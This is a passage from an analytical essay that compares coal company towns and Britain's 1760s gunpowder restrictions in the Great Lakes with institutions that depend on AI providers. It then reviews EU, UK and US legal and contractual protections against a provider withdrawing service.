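In the early 1920s, 65% to 80% of coal miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10% to 20% in most of the Midwest, according to Boyd's *The Company Town*. Companies that opened mines in remote places had to provide housing. Miners could usually keep their houses only as long as they kept their jobs, and the company could generally end the lease with five days' notice. Companies commonly evicted strikers. They often ran the shop as well, and some kept out pedlars and deliveries from other stores.

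Many of these companies also issued scrip, a private currency for their own stores. *Private Production of Scrip-Money in the Isolated Community* (Timberlake, 1987) explains that scrip appeared at various times and places in the United States between 1820 and 1940, although federal law prohibited it. A miner who ran short before payday could draw scrip against wages and spend it at full value in the company store. According to the West Virginia encyclopedia e-WV, the company would not exchange scrip for cash, and nearby independent stores often accepted it only at a discount of 10% to 30%. To get cash, the miner had to sell the scrip to a trader at a loss.

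Some workers took most of their pay in such forms. A Tennessee ruling, *Cambria Coal Co. v. Cooper*, quotes an earlier case in which "coal orders" made up about 75% of all wages. It also describes an ironworks and mine at Dayton, Tennessee, whose 500 to 600 workers could on any day draw orders on the company's store, called "punchouts".

### Fishback's test of the popular picture

In the song "Sixteen Tons", a miner owes his soul to the company store. The economist Price Fishback tested that picture in *Did Coal Miners "Owe Their Souls to the Company Store"?* (1986). He argues that miners compared whole jobs, each with its own wage, house and store. High store prices amounted to lower pay, so a company that overcharged had to raise wages or risk losing its men to other mines. During one boom, a mine operator attracted workers by cutting store prices "to the bone".

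Between 1910 and 1923, 16% to 37% of the men brought to the Stonega Coke and Coal Company's mines left without doing any work, often for other mines.

Fishback drew on two federal investigations, published in 1911 and 1925, and on Stonega's accounts. In 1922, company stores in southern West Virginia charged 4.2% more for food than independent stores did, and those in Alabama charged 7% more. Food took about 45% of a southern West Virginia miner's budget, so the higher prices there added roughly 2% to the cost of living. Stonega's stores made a profit of 10% to 15% of sales up to 1915 and about 6% from 1916 to 1929. Companies deducted no more than 60% of most miners' pay for scrip and paid the rest in cash on payday. They seldom let a debt run longer than two weeks.

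Some evidence points the other way. Boyd cites a 1913 article that reported an average markup of 62% on the black powder companies sold to their miners, which a survey of food prices would miss. According to the 1910 census, many mines lost money on coal and survived on what they sold to their own workers. Fishback also accepts that conditions varied with the demand for labour. In a slump, when other mines were not hiring, a miner had much less protection.

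Boyd compared food prices between districts rather than between neighbouring stores. Food was up to 15% cheaper in states such as Illinois and Ohio, where fewer miners lived in company towns, and real incomes in Illinois were about 70% higher. Boyd infers that miners moved easily within a mining district but not between districts. If so, competition kept prices similar at neighbouring stores while the whole region stayed expensive. In reply to a similar claim, Fishback argues that many men moved in and out of coal mining altogether. The income gap is also weak evidence against company towns in particular, because Illinois miners had a strong union.

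The song is therefore wrong that most miners were permanently in debt, and the stores were much less extortionate than their reputation. But prices only reflect what a company took in an ordinary month. The five-day lease mattered most during a strike, when a family could lose its house just as its wages stopped. Even a company that ran a fair shop could threaten every miner in the town with eviction.

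Competition also protects workers only while employers compete for them. Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* describes how the 24 railroads at Chicago had stopped competing for switchmen, the workers who move trains between tracks. The commissioners wrote that to a switchman looking for better pay, the railroads were "virtually one".

### What each remedy changed

Some states tried to give miners control of their wages through laws against payment in goods. An 1891 West Virginia law allowed scrip only as a promise to pay the stated sum in legal money, but e-WV reports that the penalties were negligible and nobody enforced it. Tennessee required employers to redeem store orders in cash, and the US Supreme Court upheld that law in 1901. A miner with cash could shop elsewhere but still depended on the company for a house and a job.

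On 24 October 1898, the Supreme Court of Illinois ruled, with three judges dissenting, that the Pullman company had no power to own the town where it housed its workers (*People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*). Its 1867 charter allowed it to make and sell railway cars and to hold the land it needed for that business. The company argued that skilled workers would not have come to empty land without houses. The court answered that the site was on a railway line close to Chicago, so private builders and shopkeepers would have followed the factory. It accepted that a remote mine or sawmill might have to house its workers.

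The separation was slow, and most of the town was sold only in 1907, when residents had the first option to buy. It also rested mainly on the wording of one charter. Most American corporations can now pursue any lawful business, so a court could hardly use the same argument to stop an AI provider from also selling cloud storage and office software.

A third remedy limited the rules an owner could enforce without changing who owned the town. Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, Alabama, belonged to the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation, which also paid the deputy sheriff who policed it. A Jehovah's Witness was handing out religious literature on a pavement near the post office when the deputy arrested her for staying on private property after a warning. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned her conviction in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion," wrote Justice Hugo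 Black, who reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for its own advantage, the more its rights are limited by those of the people who use the property.

The ruling protected speech in a town that was open to the public, but the court accepted in a footnote that Alabama law let the company close the town to the public entirely. Courts have since refused to apply the decision to ordinary shopping centres or to online platforms such as YouTube, so it would be a weak basis for challenging a provider's usage policy. It also does not help a customer whose service is about to end, which is the problem that modern proposals for a duty to serve are meant to address.

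Boyd attributes the decline of company towns largely to cars and roads. Once miners could drive to work, they no longer had to live beside the mine and could change jobs without moving. That probably helped most miners more than any of the three legal remedies did.

### How far the comparison goes

A ministry that gets its AI model, document storage and email from one company resembles a Pullman tenant, because leaving the company means replacing everything it supplies. Suppose the model takes two months to replace, the email three and the document storage four. If one small team has to replace them one after another, switching takes nine months. With separate suppliers, the ministry could replace only the one it had quarrelled with, which would take two months if that were the model's supplier. The provider's usage policy also resembles the notice in Chickasaw's shops, because in both cases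 the owner sets rules that affect members of the public who never agreed to them.

Like Xu and colleagues' model, Fishback's results suggest that a fair price does not prove that a customer can easily leave.

But institutions are much stronger than tenants. A ministry has lawyers and a budget. Pullman could cut Coombs's hours and still charge him the same rent, but an AI provider does not control the income of a ministry or a hospital. An institution can also keep a second supplier in reserve, as some of the developers in Kim's study did, while few miners could keep a spare house and job. It can buy from a rival in another city without moving.

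Being able to buy from rivals helps less if the rivals act together, as the Chicago railroads did, or if one government gives them all the same order.

Pullman's workers had bargaining power that AI customers mostly lack. The company could not build cars without them, and through their union they stopped trains across much of the country. Losing one hospital would barely affect an AI provider with thousands of accounts, and hospitals have no comparable organisation for withdrawing their business together.

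## Colonial supply dependence: gunpowder in the Great Lakes, 1760 to 1766

The Indigenous nations around the Great Lakes relied on Europeans for guns and gunpowder. For much of the eighteenth century, they could get them from both France and Britain, because both wanted their furs and their help in war. When Britain conquered Canada in 1760, it became almost the only supplier, and its commander in North America, General Jeffery Amherst, soon cut back what the nations received.

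### How the need for powder arose

David Silverman argues in *Thundersticks*, which he summarises in *Firearms and the Violent Transformation of Native America* (Holden, 2016), that Indigenous fighters preferred the musket for ambushes and sieges, and that hunters used it too. He disagrees with historians who have argued that Native Americans valued early muskets mainly because the noise and smoke frightened people. Nations that had guns, such as the Five Nations Iroquois, could take captives and hunting grounds from those that did not, so their neighbours had to arm as well. Each nation then needed guns to hold the hunting grounds that supplied the furs it traded for guns.

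A musket lasts for years but is useless without powder, which the nations around the lakes did not make. Men learned to cast lead shot and do simple repairs, but they still wanted European gunsmiths. The gun was like a perpetual licence in the VMware dispute, and the powder was like a subscription.

Europeans needed these customers too, because Native hunters supplied most of the colonies' furs. A trader who refused them powder or repairs on acceptable terms could lose their business or even his life. Rivalry between the empires strengthened the nations' position. Algonquian-speaking peoples often played the French and British off against each other, according to the Newberry Library's *Native Nations in an Age of Empire and Revolution, 1750-1783*. The historian Richard White called the resulting world of mutual accommodation a "middle ground".

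The French gave large presents, including ammunition, three or four times a year. British officers tended to think of these as bribes or charity. The nations saw them partly as rent. As Watson (2012) explains in *Holding the line*, a study of the British Army's dealings with Native Americans, the nations believed they had never given up the land under the French forts and had only let the French use it in return for trade and gifts.

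### Amherst's restrictions

Amherst wanted to save money because the war had nearly doubled Britain's national debt. He also believed that presents made people idle, and that without presents hunters would work harder and buy what they needed with furs. On 2 November 1760, about two months after the French surrender at Montreal, an officer asked him how much ammunition to give out. Amherst answered "the less the better", reasoning that the nations "cannot now get any Ammunition Elsewhere".

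Amherst expected hunters to barter skins for powder instead of relying on presents, but they needed powder to get the skins. Watson finds that honest traders and trade goods were scarce in the first years of British rule, and that many of the traders who came charged inflated prices for poor stock. Presents therefore became more important just as Amherst was reducing them. In September 1762 he ordered Sir William Johnson, who managed British diplomacy with the northern nations, to ask him in advance for any powder Johnson wanted to give away.

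Amherst also used the restrictions to demand the return of captives. During the war, Native fighters had captured well over a thousand colonists and adopted many of them into their families. In July 1762 Amherst argued that the nations' failure to return these captives was reason enough to stop all presents, and he noted that restraining trade had recently made the Cherokees give up their captives. This was an attempted veto, since he was withholding supplies to change what his customers did. But Native leaders could not force families to give up adopted relatives, and some of those relatives did not want to leave.

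The quantities in dispute could be small. In January 1763 the commander at Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, hesitated over a request for 45 pounds of powder and 90 pounds of lead, enough for perhaps 3,000 shots. Some officers in isolated, crumbling forts quietly gave presents anyway, though Amherst might refuse to repay them. When two senior officers proposed a fixed yearly sum for gifts, Amherst turned them down, confident that the nations had "neither the means, or opportunity of hurting us".

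### The causes of the war

In 1763, nations from the Senecas in the east to the Illinois in the west attacked the British posts and took all but Niagara, Detroit and Fort Pitt, according to White's *Pontiac and the restoration of the middle ground* (2012). The conflict is named after Pontiac, an Ottawa leader who besieged Detroit.

Ammunition was only one of the causes. Watson puts most weight on the British occupation of the region. In 1758 Britain had promised not to build permanent settlements in the Ohio country, but by April 1761 more than 160 houses stood outside Fort Pitt. In April 1763 the commander at Detroit reported that several nations "say We mean to make Slaves of them" by taking so many posts. They feared domination in Pettit's sense. Until that spring, the nations could hope that a peace treaty would bring the French back. Then they learned that France had ceded Canada and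 the Ohio country to Britain.

Gregory Dowd's *War under Heaven* (2002) emphasises respect more than land. According to Shannon's review, *A Redesigned Pontiac for the Twenty-First Century*, Dowd argues that British officers understood Native diplomacy but abandoned it because, with the French gone, they thought they could do as they pleased. Watson agrees about Amherst but not about the officers who begged him to change course.

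The explanations overlap, because a British officer who refused a keg of powder left hunters short, withheld what they considered rent and insulted an ally. In Macmillan's *The American Promise*, the Ojibwa chief Minavavana tells an English trader that the king "has never sent us any presents" or made a treaty, and that the two sides are therefore still at war.

Religion also united the fighters. Neolin, a Delaware prophet, taught that Native people should end their dependence on Europeans by refusing to trade with them and giving up all European goods, including weapons, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *Pontiac's Rebellion*. Pontiac drew on this teaching to recruit allies, but he also wanted the French back as a counterweight to Britain. Mullin (1993) argues in *Sir William Johnson's Reliance on the Six Nations* that for the Delawares, the war was partly a revolt against the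 Six Nations Iroquois, through whom Britain conducted much of its diplomacy.

Amherst had also overestimated his control of the supply. In Pontiac's War, as in other wars, some traders kept selling arms to the government's enemies despite the risk of execution, according to Silverman's summary. French traders remained in the Illinois country, where Britain had not yet taken over the forts.

### What Britain changed after 1763

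London replaced Amherst with General Thomas Gage, who understood that the nations had lost their second supplier. He wrote in January 1764 that they "saw us sole Masters of the Country, the Balance of Power broke". Gage resumed giving presents, though "with a sparing hand". He told officers to treat visitors respectfully and to get the local nations' permission before building new posts. Colonel Henry Bouquet, who had asked for a yearly gift fund, wrote in November 1764 that a few well-placed presents would certainly have prevented the war.

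According to Blevins's notes on *The Middle Ground*, White argues that the war forced Britain to change its approach. But Watson finds that Britain conceded almost nothing in the peace terms and demanded the return of captives, the removal of French people from Native villages, and more land. The nations therefore regained some of their supplies in practice, but Britain made no binding promise to keep providing them.

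Gage restored the gifts, but he also wanted to end what was left of the French trade so that no competitor would make them necessary. Once Britain held the Illinois forts, he wrote, the local nations would see that "they Must depend upon the English alone, for all their Supplys".

When Pontiac made peace with Johnson in July 1766, he was already losing influence to a Shawnee rival, Charlot Kaské. Mullin argues that Johnson, by recognising Pontiac as an ally and giving him goods to distribute, offered him a way to recover his standing. A supplier that chooses who receives its goods can affect who leads its customers, even without threatening to cut anyone off.

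Gage had nearly the same monopoly as Amherst but used it more gently, mainly because he and the government in London now knew how expensive a war could be. The restrictions had hurt the supplier too, as in Hirschman's account of trade, but through fighting rather than lost sales.

### White and Silverman on dependence

White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983) describes how trade with Europeans could erode a people's ability to support itself. It studies the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos, who lived far from the Great Lakes. Among the Choctaws, in the Southeast, the deerskin trade and liquor increased demand for European goods. Hunters paid for these goods by killing too many deer, and the nation was destitute by the time the United States removed it from its land in the 1830s. Miller's review (1984) describes the end state of what White calls dependency as complete entanglement in a system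 that people needed for basic subsistence but could hardly control.

Silverman holds that reliance on European weapons never made Native nations politically or economically dependent on colonial states. Native nations deliberately kept several suppliers, including rival empires, different English colonies and other Native nations acting as middlemen. If one supplier raised prices or became an enemy, they could buy from another. Most nations were still well armed when the colonial powers subjugated them, so Silverman does not think a shortage of guns explains their defeat.

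In *Untangling the Roots of Dependency*, Van Hoak (1999) argues that White made the Choctaws look more helpless than they were, partly by taking their customary self-deprecation at diplomatic meetings as evidence of need. British officers at Fort Pitt may likewise have mistaken a diplomatic manner for begging.

The two accounts can be reconciled because White and Silverman describe different dangers. Competition among suppliers protects a customer against the demands of any one of them, but it doesn't stop the customer from using up its own means of support. Competing buyers might even have encouraged the Choctaws to kill more deer. A hospital with two AI suppliers could likewise keep its bargaining power while its staff forgot how to work without AI.

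The Great Lakes case is difficult for Silverman's broadest claim. Amherst caused hardship and tried to extract a political concession, but he did not get it by withholding presents. Large numbers of captives came back only in late 1764, after Bouquet had marched an army to within reach of the Shawnee and Delaware towns.

The best evidence about supplier power comes from comparing the years before and after 1760. The nations had used European guns for generations, and their need for powder did not suddenly grow when Montreal fell. But they had lost their second supplier, and within two months Amherst was restricting ammunition explicitly because they could not get it elsewhere. That loss therefore shifted power far more than the use of foreign goods did. Britain's debt and Amherst's contempt for Native people help explain why he used that power so harshly. The French defeat also meant that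 Britain no longer had to compete for allies, so the nations lost bargaining power as well as a source of powder.

### The argument about digital colonialism

Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* (2019) describes a similar dependence in modern technology. Using South Africa as its main case, it argues that American companies dominate the Global South through their control of software, hardware and network connections. Kwet compares this control to colonial powers' ownership of the ports and railways through which a colony's wealth left. He thinks it lets the companies collect rent and data and shape what people can do with their computers. As a remedy, he proposes technology that its users control, including free software, whose code anyone may inspect and change.

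In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare collecting data about people's lives to seizing land and resources. They call the data collection "data colonialism" but accept that it lacks the physical violence of historical colonialism.

The main objection is that the word "colonialism" puts a commercial relationship in the same category as conquest and dispossession. *Decolonization is not a metaphor* (2012), by Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, does not discuss technology suppliers, but it makes the underlying point that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and that looser uses of the word obscure this. The events of 1763 strengthen the objection considerably, because a ministry that signs a bad software contract suffers nothing comparable. Amherst threatened to exterminate whole nations, and the British gave Native people blankets infected with smallpox.

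The word "colonial" can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. Rwanda's government chose Babyl by contract and lost it because Babyl's parent company failed, so a theory of imperial control explains little about the collapse. Kwet's narrower claim, that countries without their own suppliers bargain from a weak position, is much stronger and does not need the colonial label.

The Great Lakes case suggests judging that weakness by how many independent suppliers a country can turn to, rather than by how much foreign technology it uses. A national AI programme could then be worthwhile as one more source, even if most institutions kept using foreign models. But two American providers are less independent of each other than France and Britain were, because both are subject to US government orders.

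A government can also enforce a cut-off of hosted AI much better than Amherst could enforce his restrictions on powder. Hunters could still use the powder they had, and smugglers could bring more. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no stock to use up, and no trader could sell them the model without the government's knowledge.

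## Laws and contracts that limit a supplier's power to withdraw

A hospital cannot stockpile hosted AI, so it needs a law or a contract that keeps the service running, or at least lets the hospital leave with its records. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with cloud computing and banking in mind, so it is sometimes unclear whether they cover an AI provider.

### The EU Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. It applies to "data processing services", which are roughly online services that supply computing resources on demand and let customers configure and scale them. The customer must be in the EU but the provider can be anywhere, according to the law firm Mishcon, and the customer can leave partway through a fixed term. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, points out that customers on free plans have the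 same right.

| Stage of the switch | Time limit | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's notice that it is leaving | At most two months | Nobody can lengthen it |
| Transition to the new supplier | At most 30 days | The provider, to seven months at most in exceptional cases; the customer, once, for as long as it thinks it needs |
| Retrieval of data afterwards | At least 30 days | The contract can allow more |

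The contract stays in force during the transition. The provider has to help the customer switch and keep the service running, according to the text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge the customer only what the switch costs it, and after that it may not charge for switching at all. It can still demand a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, as Deloitte Legal notes, so leaving a three-year deal in its first year may remain expensive.

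The two-month limit restricts how long a provider can hold a customer that wants to leave, but it does not require the provider to give notice of its own plans. A customer that dislikes new terms could still start a switch and extend the transition, during which the old contract would stay in force. For a hospital that needs six months to test a replacement, that could be more useful than an ordinary notice clause. However, most AI contracts let the provider retire a model at short notice, and that term presumably also applies during the transition.

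It is uncertain whether a hosted model counts as a data processing service under the EU Data Act. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, suggests that the answer depends on the kind of service. The European Commission's non-binding guidance excludes music streaming because the customer is buying music, not computing resources. An API that bills by the token, a small chunk of text, and expands with demand looks much more like cloud computing, and Gauci finds it hard to read the Act in a way that excludes it. Model platforms run by cloud companies, such as Amazon's Bedrock, fit the definition even more clearly. An ordinary consumer chatbot probably falls outside it, and business versions lie in between, depending on how much the customer can configure.

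This reading is persuasive, though an API customer is also paying for answers and doesn't control the machines that produce them. The EU's Court of Justice may have to decide. In the meantime, when an office uses AI through a vendor's finished product, only the vendor may have the right to switch. A ministry that commissions a mostly custom-built system also loses some of the Act's protections, including the ban on switching fees, because the Act doesn't apply them to such services.

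Even if the Act applies, it covers only part of what an institution would need to take to another provider. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the portable material as essentially what the customer uploaded, which includes prompts, documents and fine-tuning examples. The Act's definition also includes output generated by the customer's use, so a log of past answers should qualify. The customer can take embeddings too, but another provider's model cannot use them. Gauci finds nothing in the Act that gives a customer access to the model's weights, so those stay with the provider. A fine-tuned version would probably stay as well, because it consists of adjustments to a model that the provider owns.

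The Act requires suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, to help a departing customer get comparable results from its new supplier. It doesn't extend that duty to more complex services, which would include hosted models. The Act therefore makes files cheaper to move but does little to reduce the testing, which takes up most of the time a hospital needs to switch.

### Rules for banks in the EU and Britain

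The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies to prepare for losing a technology supplier. Since January 2025, a firm has had to consider how easily it could replace a supplier before relying on it for an important function. The firm must also have a tested exit plan and a contract that requires the supplier to keep serving it through an "adequate" transition period. DORA sets no fixed length for this period but ties it to the complexity of the service.

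In the first section's formula, DORA requires a bank to make N at least as long as T. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to dealing directly with the gap in service. The duty falls on the bank, so an AI provider could decline the clause and lose the business. But every EU bank has to ask for much the same thing, so the provider would be giving up a whole industry. A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA* adds that the Data Act's fixed periods give these exit plans a timetable.

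An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if many banks use it at once, because the rival they all move to might not have enough machines for them. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Regulators worry about concentration risk, the danger that many institutions fail together because they share a supplier. The European Central Bank warned in November 2026 that a small group of AI providers could spread trouble even among firms that use them for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

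Under DORA, the EU's three financial authorities directly supervise the most important suppliers. They published their first list of these critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, using the registers of technology contracts that financial firms have to keep (ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025)). The 19 suppliers on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

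At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, though the authorities have set no date for adding them. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had shown an interest in joining, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Supervision is a burden, but it might also reassure banks that are nervous about buying from them.

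A supervised provider could still withdraw, because the overseers have no power to order it to keep serving a customer. They can demand information, inspect the company, recommend changes, and fine it if it obstructs them. If it ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the service, which would cause the interruption that DORA is meant to prevent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some risk managers also doubt how much control the EU has over the American parents of the listed subsidiaries.

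Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties". The Treasury named the first four, the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, with effect from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial software, data or payment systems. The list includes no specialist AI developer, and Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, notes that the Treasury expects it to stay short and that supervision covers only particular services.

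The British rules require a designated supplier to have arrangements for ending its critical services in an orderly way, whatever the reason, and for handing them over to someone else where possible. If the Treasury designated an AI provider, the provider would have to consider, before any dispute, how a bank could leave it. The bank would still have a duty to make its own contingency plan.

Neither system protects hospitals or ministries. A bank has a legal duty to plan its exit from an AI provider in this detail, but a hospital does not. Yet losing a triage tool may harm a hospital's patients, while losing a chatbot for a week may inconvenience a bank's customers. The difference in legal duty probably has more to do with the 2008 financial crisis than with any comparison of the harm.

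### How the US government buys AI

The US government has tried to protect itself through purchasing rules. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which told civilian agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI by seeking contract terms on data portability, knowledge transfer and price transparency. The memorandum binds agencies but not sellers, so it protects an agency only if that agency insists on those terms and is prepared to buy elsewhere.

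The General Services Administration (GSA) then drafted a single clause for every agency that buys through it. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released in March, included an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. This was the civilian version of the Pentagon's demand to Anthropic. The draft also required open formats and a full export of the government's data, including conversation histories, in a form that another system could import.

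The most useful term for an agency facing a model retirement required the contractor to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side before the replacement, for 30 days if the change was major and 15 if it was minor. A veterans' hospital with a stored set of test cases could check a new model in that time, but it could not complete the 46-day comparison on new patients described earlier.

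Contractors objected strongly to the March draft. GSA published a much revised version in June that protected trade secrets and gave contractors a chance to fix faults before the government ended a contract, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm Jenner reports that the March draft had held contractors responsible for every AI company in their supply chain, and that the June draft matched each company's duties to its role.

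The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, so it applies before the formal rule, which will involve another round of public comment. Officials can add the clause to new and existing contracts. It overrides conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). That matters because a provider's standard terms contain most of its means of control.

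The clause does more to help the government leave a supplier than to stop a supplier from withdrawing. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can suspend its use of a model at any time. If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor must pay towards the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the order. This payment does not apply to a supplier that withdraws.

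A contractor also has seven days to report a material change that makes a model noticeably more biased, less accurate or less safe. In the March draft, the seven days started when the contractor identified the change, so an agency could learn of it after the model had begun giving worse answers. The deadline should still shorten the time staff unknowingly rely on a changed model, but it gives them no time to prepare for the change.

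Low prices work against these protections. In August 2025, under GSA's OneGov programme, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their business products to federal agencies for $1, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. Critics warned that agencies would build their work around nearly free tools and then have to pay whatever the companies asked. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA announced a 40% discount on 27 October 2026 for agencies that pay for Claude by the token, with no minimum purchase. The announcement came as an earlier deal, which GSA had already extended, was nearing its end.

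A 40% discount is generous for software, but an agency whose use would cost $1 million at list prices would still pay $600,000, far more than $1. The pattern fits both the low early fees in Xu and colleagues' model and an ordinary trial offer. Having no minimum purchase helps an agency that wants to leave, if its staff can still work with something else.

### Terms an institution can ask for

An institution outside these systems has only its contract. The obvious request is longer notice, but it can also ask for help with leaving. The first section's invented customer, which loses $1.5 million for each month without service, can be used to compare the two. Suppose that help from the provider, such as exported logs and engineers' time, cuts the customer's switching cost from $2 million to $1.5 million and its switching time from four months to three.

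| Contract | Months without service | Largest demand the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two months' notice | 2 | $6 million |
| Two months' notice and help with leaving | 1 | $4 million |
| Four months' notice | 0 | $3 million |
| Four months' notice and help with leaving | 0 | $2.5 million |

On these figures, the customer should bargain for notice first, because once it has four months, help with leaving lowers the ceiling by only another $500,000. A customer whose staff would struggle to run the move might bargain for help first instead. Longer notice also helps only if it reaches somebody who acts on it, and Kim's evidence on late migrations suggests that it often doesn't.

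In a frozen-version clause, the provider promises to keep one dated model running until an agreed day. This protects the institution against the model's retirement and gradual changes in its answers. It does not fully protect against refusals, because the provider can tighten the safety classifier in front of the model without changing the model itself. An institution could ask the provider to freeze the classifier too, but the provider would have good reason to say no. If someone discovers a new way to get dangerous answers, the provider cannot wait eighteen months for a freeze to end before blocking it. The institution could more realistically ask for notice of classifier changes and access to a human reviewer.

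A clause requiring continued service during a dispute would deal with the veto most directly. The customer keeps paying, and the provider keeps serving until a court or arbitrator decides who is right. The provider will want an exception for legal or security reasons. If that exception lets it suspend service whenever it "reasonably believes" there is a risk, the clause gives the customer very little protection. The customer is much better protected if the provider has to point to a specific threat and limit the suspension to the account or feature involved.

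Customers may not recover their full losses when a supplier breaks a notice clause, because software contracts commonly limit damages for a breach to about a year's fees. Suppose a customer pays $1.2 million a year and loses $6 million when its provider leaves at once instead of giving the required four months' notice. The customer would recover at most a fifth of its loss. It should ask for a higher limit on damages for wrongful withdrawal, or for the right to seek a court order that keeps the service running, like the one Rijkswaterstaat obtained from a Dutch court.

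Most institutions can't negotiate these terms. A ministry of health might get its own, but a county clinic accepts the standard ones. Joint purchasing helps. A body like GSA can get a small agency terms it couldn't get alone, which may be the best argument for having such a body. If a clinic uses a model through its records vendor, the vendor needs matching terms from the provider, because it can't promise the clinic the model for six months when the provider has promised it for only two.

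### Holding a model in escrow

Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. The supplier leaves a copy of its source code with a neutral company, which gives the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. In principle, an AI provider could deposit a model's weights in the same way.

The weights would not be much use to most hospitals. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. A high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a hospital would need eight of them, in one expensive server, just to load the model. Serving many doctors at once would take several more servers, which the hospital would have to find quickly after a sudden cut-off. It would also need the software that runs the model, the filters around it and engineers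 who can keep the system working at any hour.

A provider has reason to refuse to put its model's weights in escrow, because they are its most valuable asset and every extra copy could be stolen. Even if it agreed, it could dispute whether the conditions for release had been met, and the customer might wait months for the copy. Escrow suits bankruptcy better, because it is usually clear when a company has failed.

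A more practical option would be a standby arrangement, in which a cloud company that already runs the model agrees to keep running it for existing customers if the provider fails or withdraws. The Pentagon had something like this with Claude, since Anthropic could not switch off the copies on other companies' platforms. A national health service might be able to buy such an arrangement for all its hospitals. It would have to test the arrangement with real workloads, because otherwise it may not work when it is needed.

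### A duty to serve

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments should regulate AI companies as they have regulated railways, telephone networks and power companies. They say a few companies dominate chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. The remedies they draw from older industries include separating businesses with conflicting interests, requiring equal treatment of customers and offering a public alternative.

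The duty to serve is the most important part of utility law for institutions that depend on a supplier. A utility has to accept all customers in its area on reasonable terms, and often cannot stop serving them when it likes. Under the US Communications Act, a telephone company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission before it discontinues service to a community. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator delay a model's retirement until hospitals had tested the replacement. It would also tie up machines running old models, and the provider would pass that cost on to all its customers.

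The main objection to a duty to serve is that it could forbid safety limits. In addition to the licence, for example, GSA's March draft included a rule that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the company's discretionary policies, although it did not require retraining. The law firm Baker Botts argues that this rule was aimed at safety filters, standing instructions and limits on use. It adds that companies program many refusals because the model is unreliable on a subject, so removing them could conflict with the draft's requirement for truthful answers. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* adds that GSA never defined "discretionary policies", and that engineers cannot easily separate a policy from a model trained to follow it.

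The objection holds for that clause but not for every duty to serve. A power company must supply a house but can refuse to connect dangerous wiring, and a railway that has to take all freight can set rules for explosives. An AI provider could likewise have to keep a customer's account open, which would remove the threat of expulsion. It could still keep its filters and decline particular tasks, as long as it published its limits in advance and applied them to everyone in the same position.

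Equal treatment is harder to require of AI providers than of electricity suppliers, however. The programmes that give vetted biologists a less restricted model treat customers differently on purpose. A strict equality rule would force the provider to offer the looser filters to everybody or nobody, and it would almost certainly choose nobody. A workable rule would have to allow differences based on verified need, and a regulator would have to judge whether a provider was using "need" as a pretext to exclude a customer it disliked.

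A duty to serve also gives the regulator power that the provider used to have. If the regulator is independent and has to give reasons for its decisions, customers are better off. If it answers to a president who is already in a dispute with the provider, the veto may just pass from the provider to the president.

### When the provider's government orders the cut-off

Almost none of these measures would have kept Fable 5 running abroad in June 2026. A contract cannot require a company to break the law it operates under, and commercial contracts usually excuse a party that stops on a government's orders. Anthropic's customers could therefore have lost the model that evening even if their contracts had guaranteed a year's notice.

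The Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with European law. This does not protect a hospital against a foreign government switching off its tools. The right to retrieve data would still help, because a customer that has lost the model may be able to collect its prompts and logs.

Supervision under DORA or the British rules would not help either, since neither the EU nor the Treasury can license an American export. The exit plans might help, because a bank that has already tested a move can carry it out whatever the reason for the cut-off, as long as the same order does not cover its new supplier. An escrow copy is useful only if it is already abroad, and sending weights across a border is much more clearly an export than answering a question. GSA's clause protects the government from its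 suppliers, but it gives a single agency no defence against an order from the president, as the Department of Veterans Affairs found in March.

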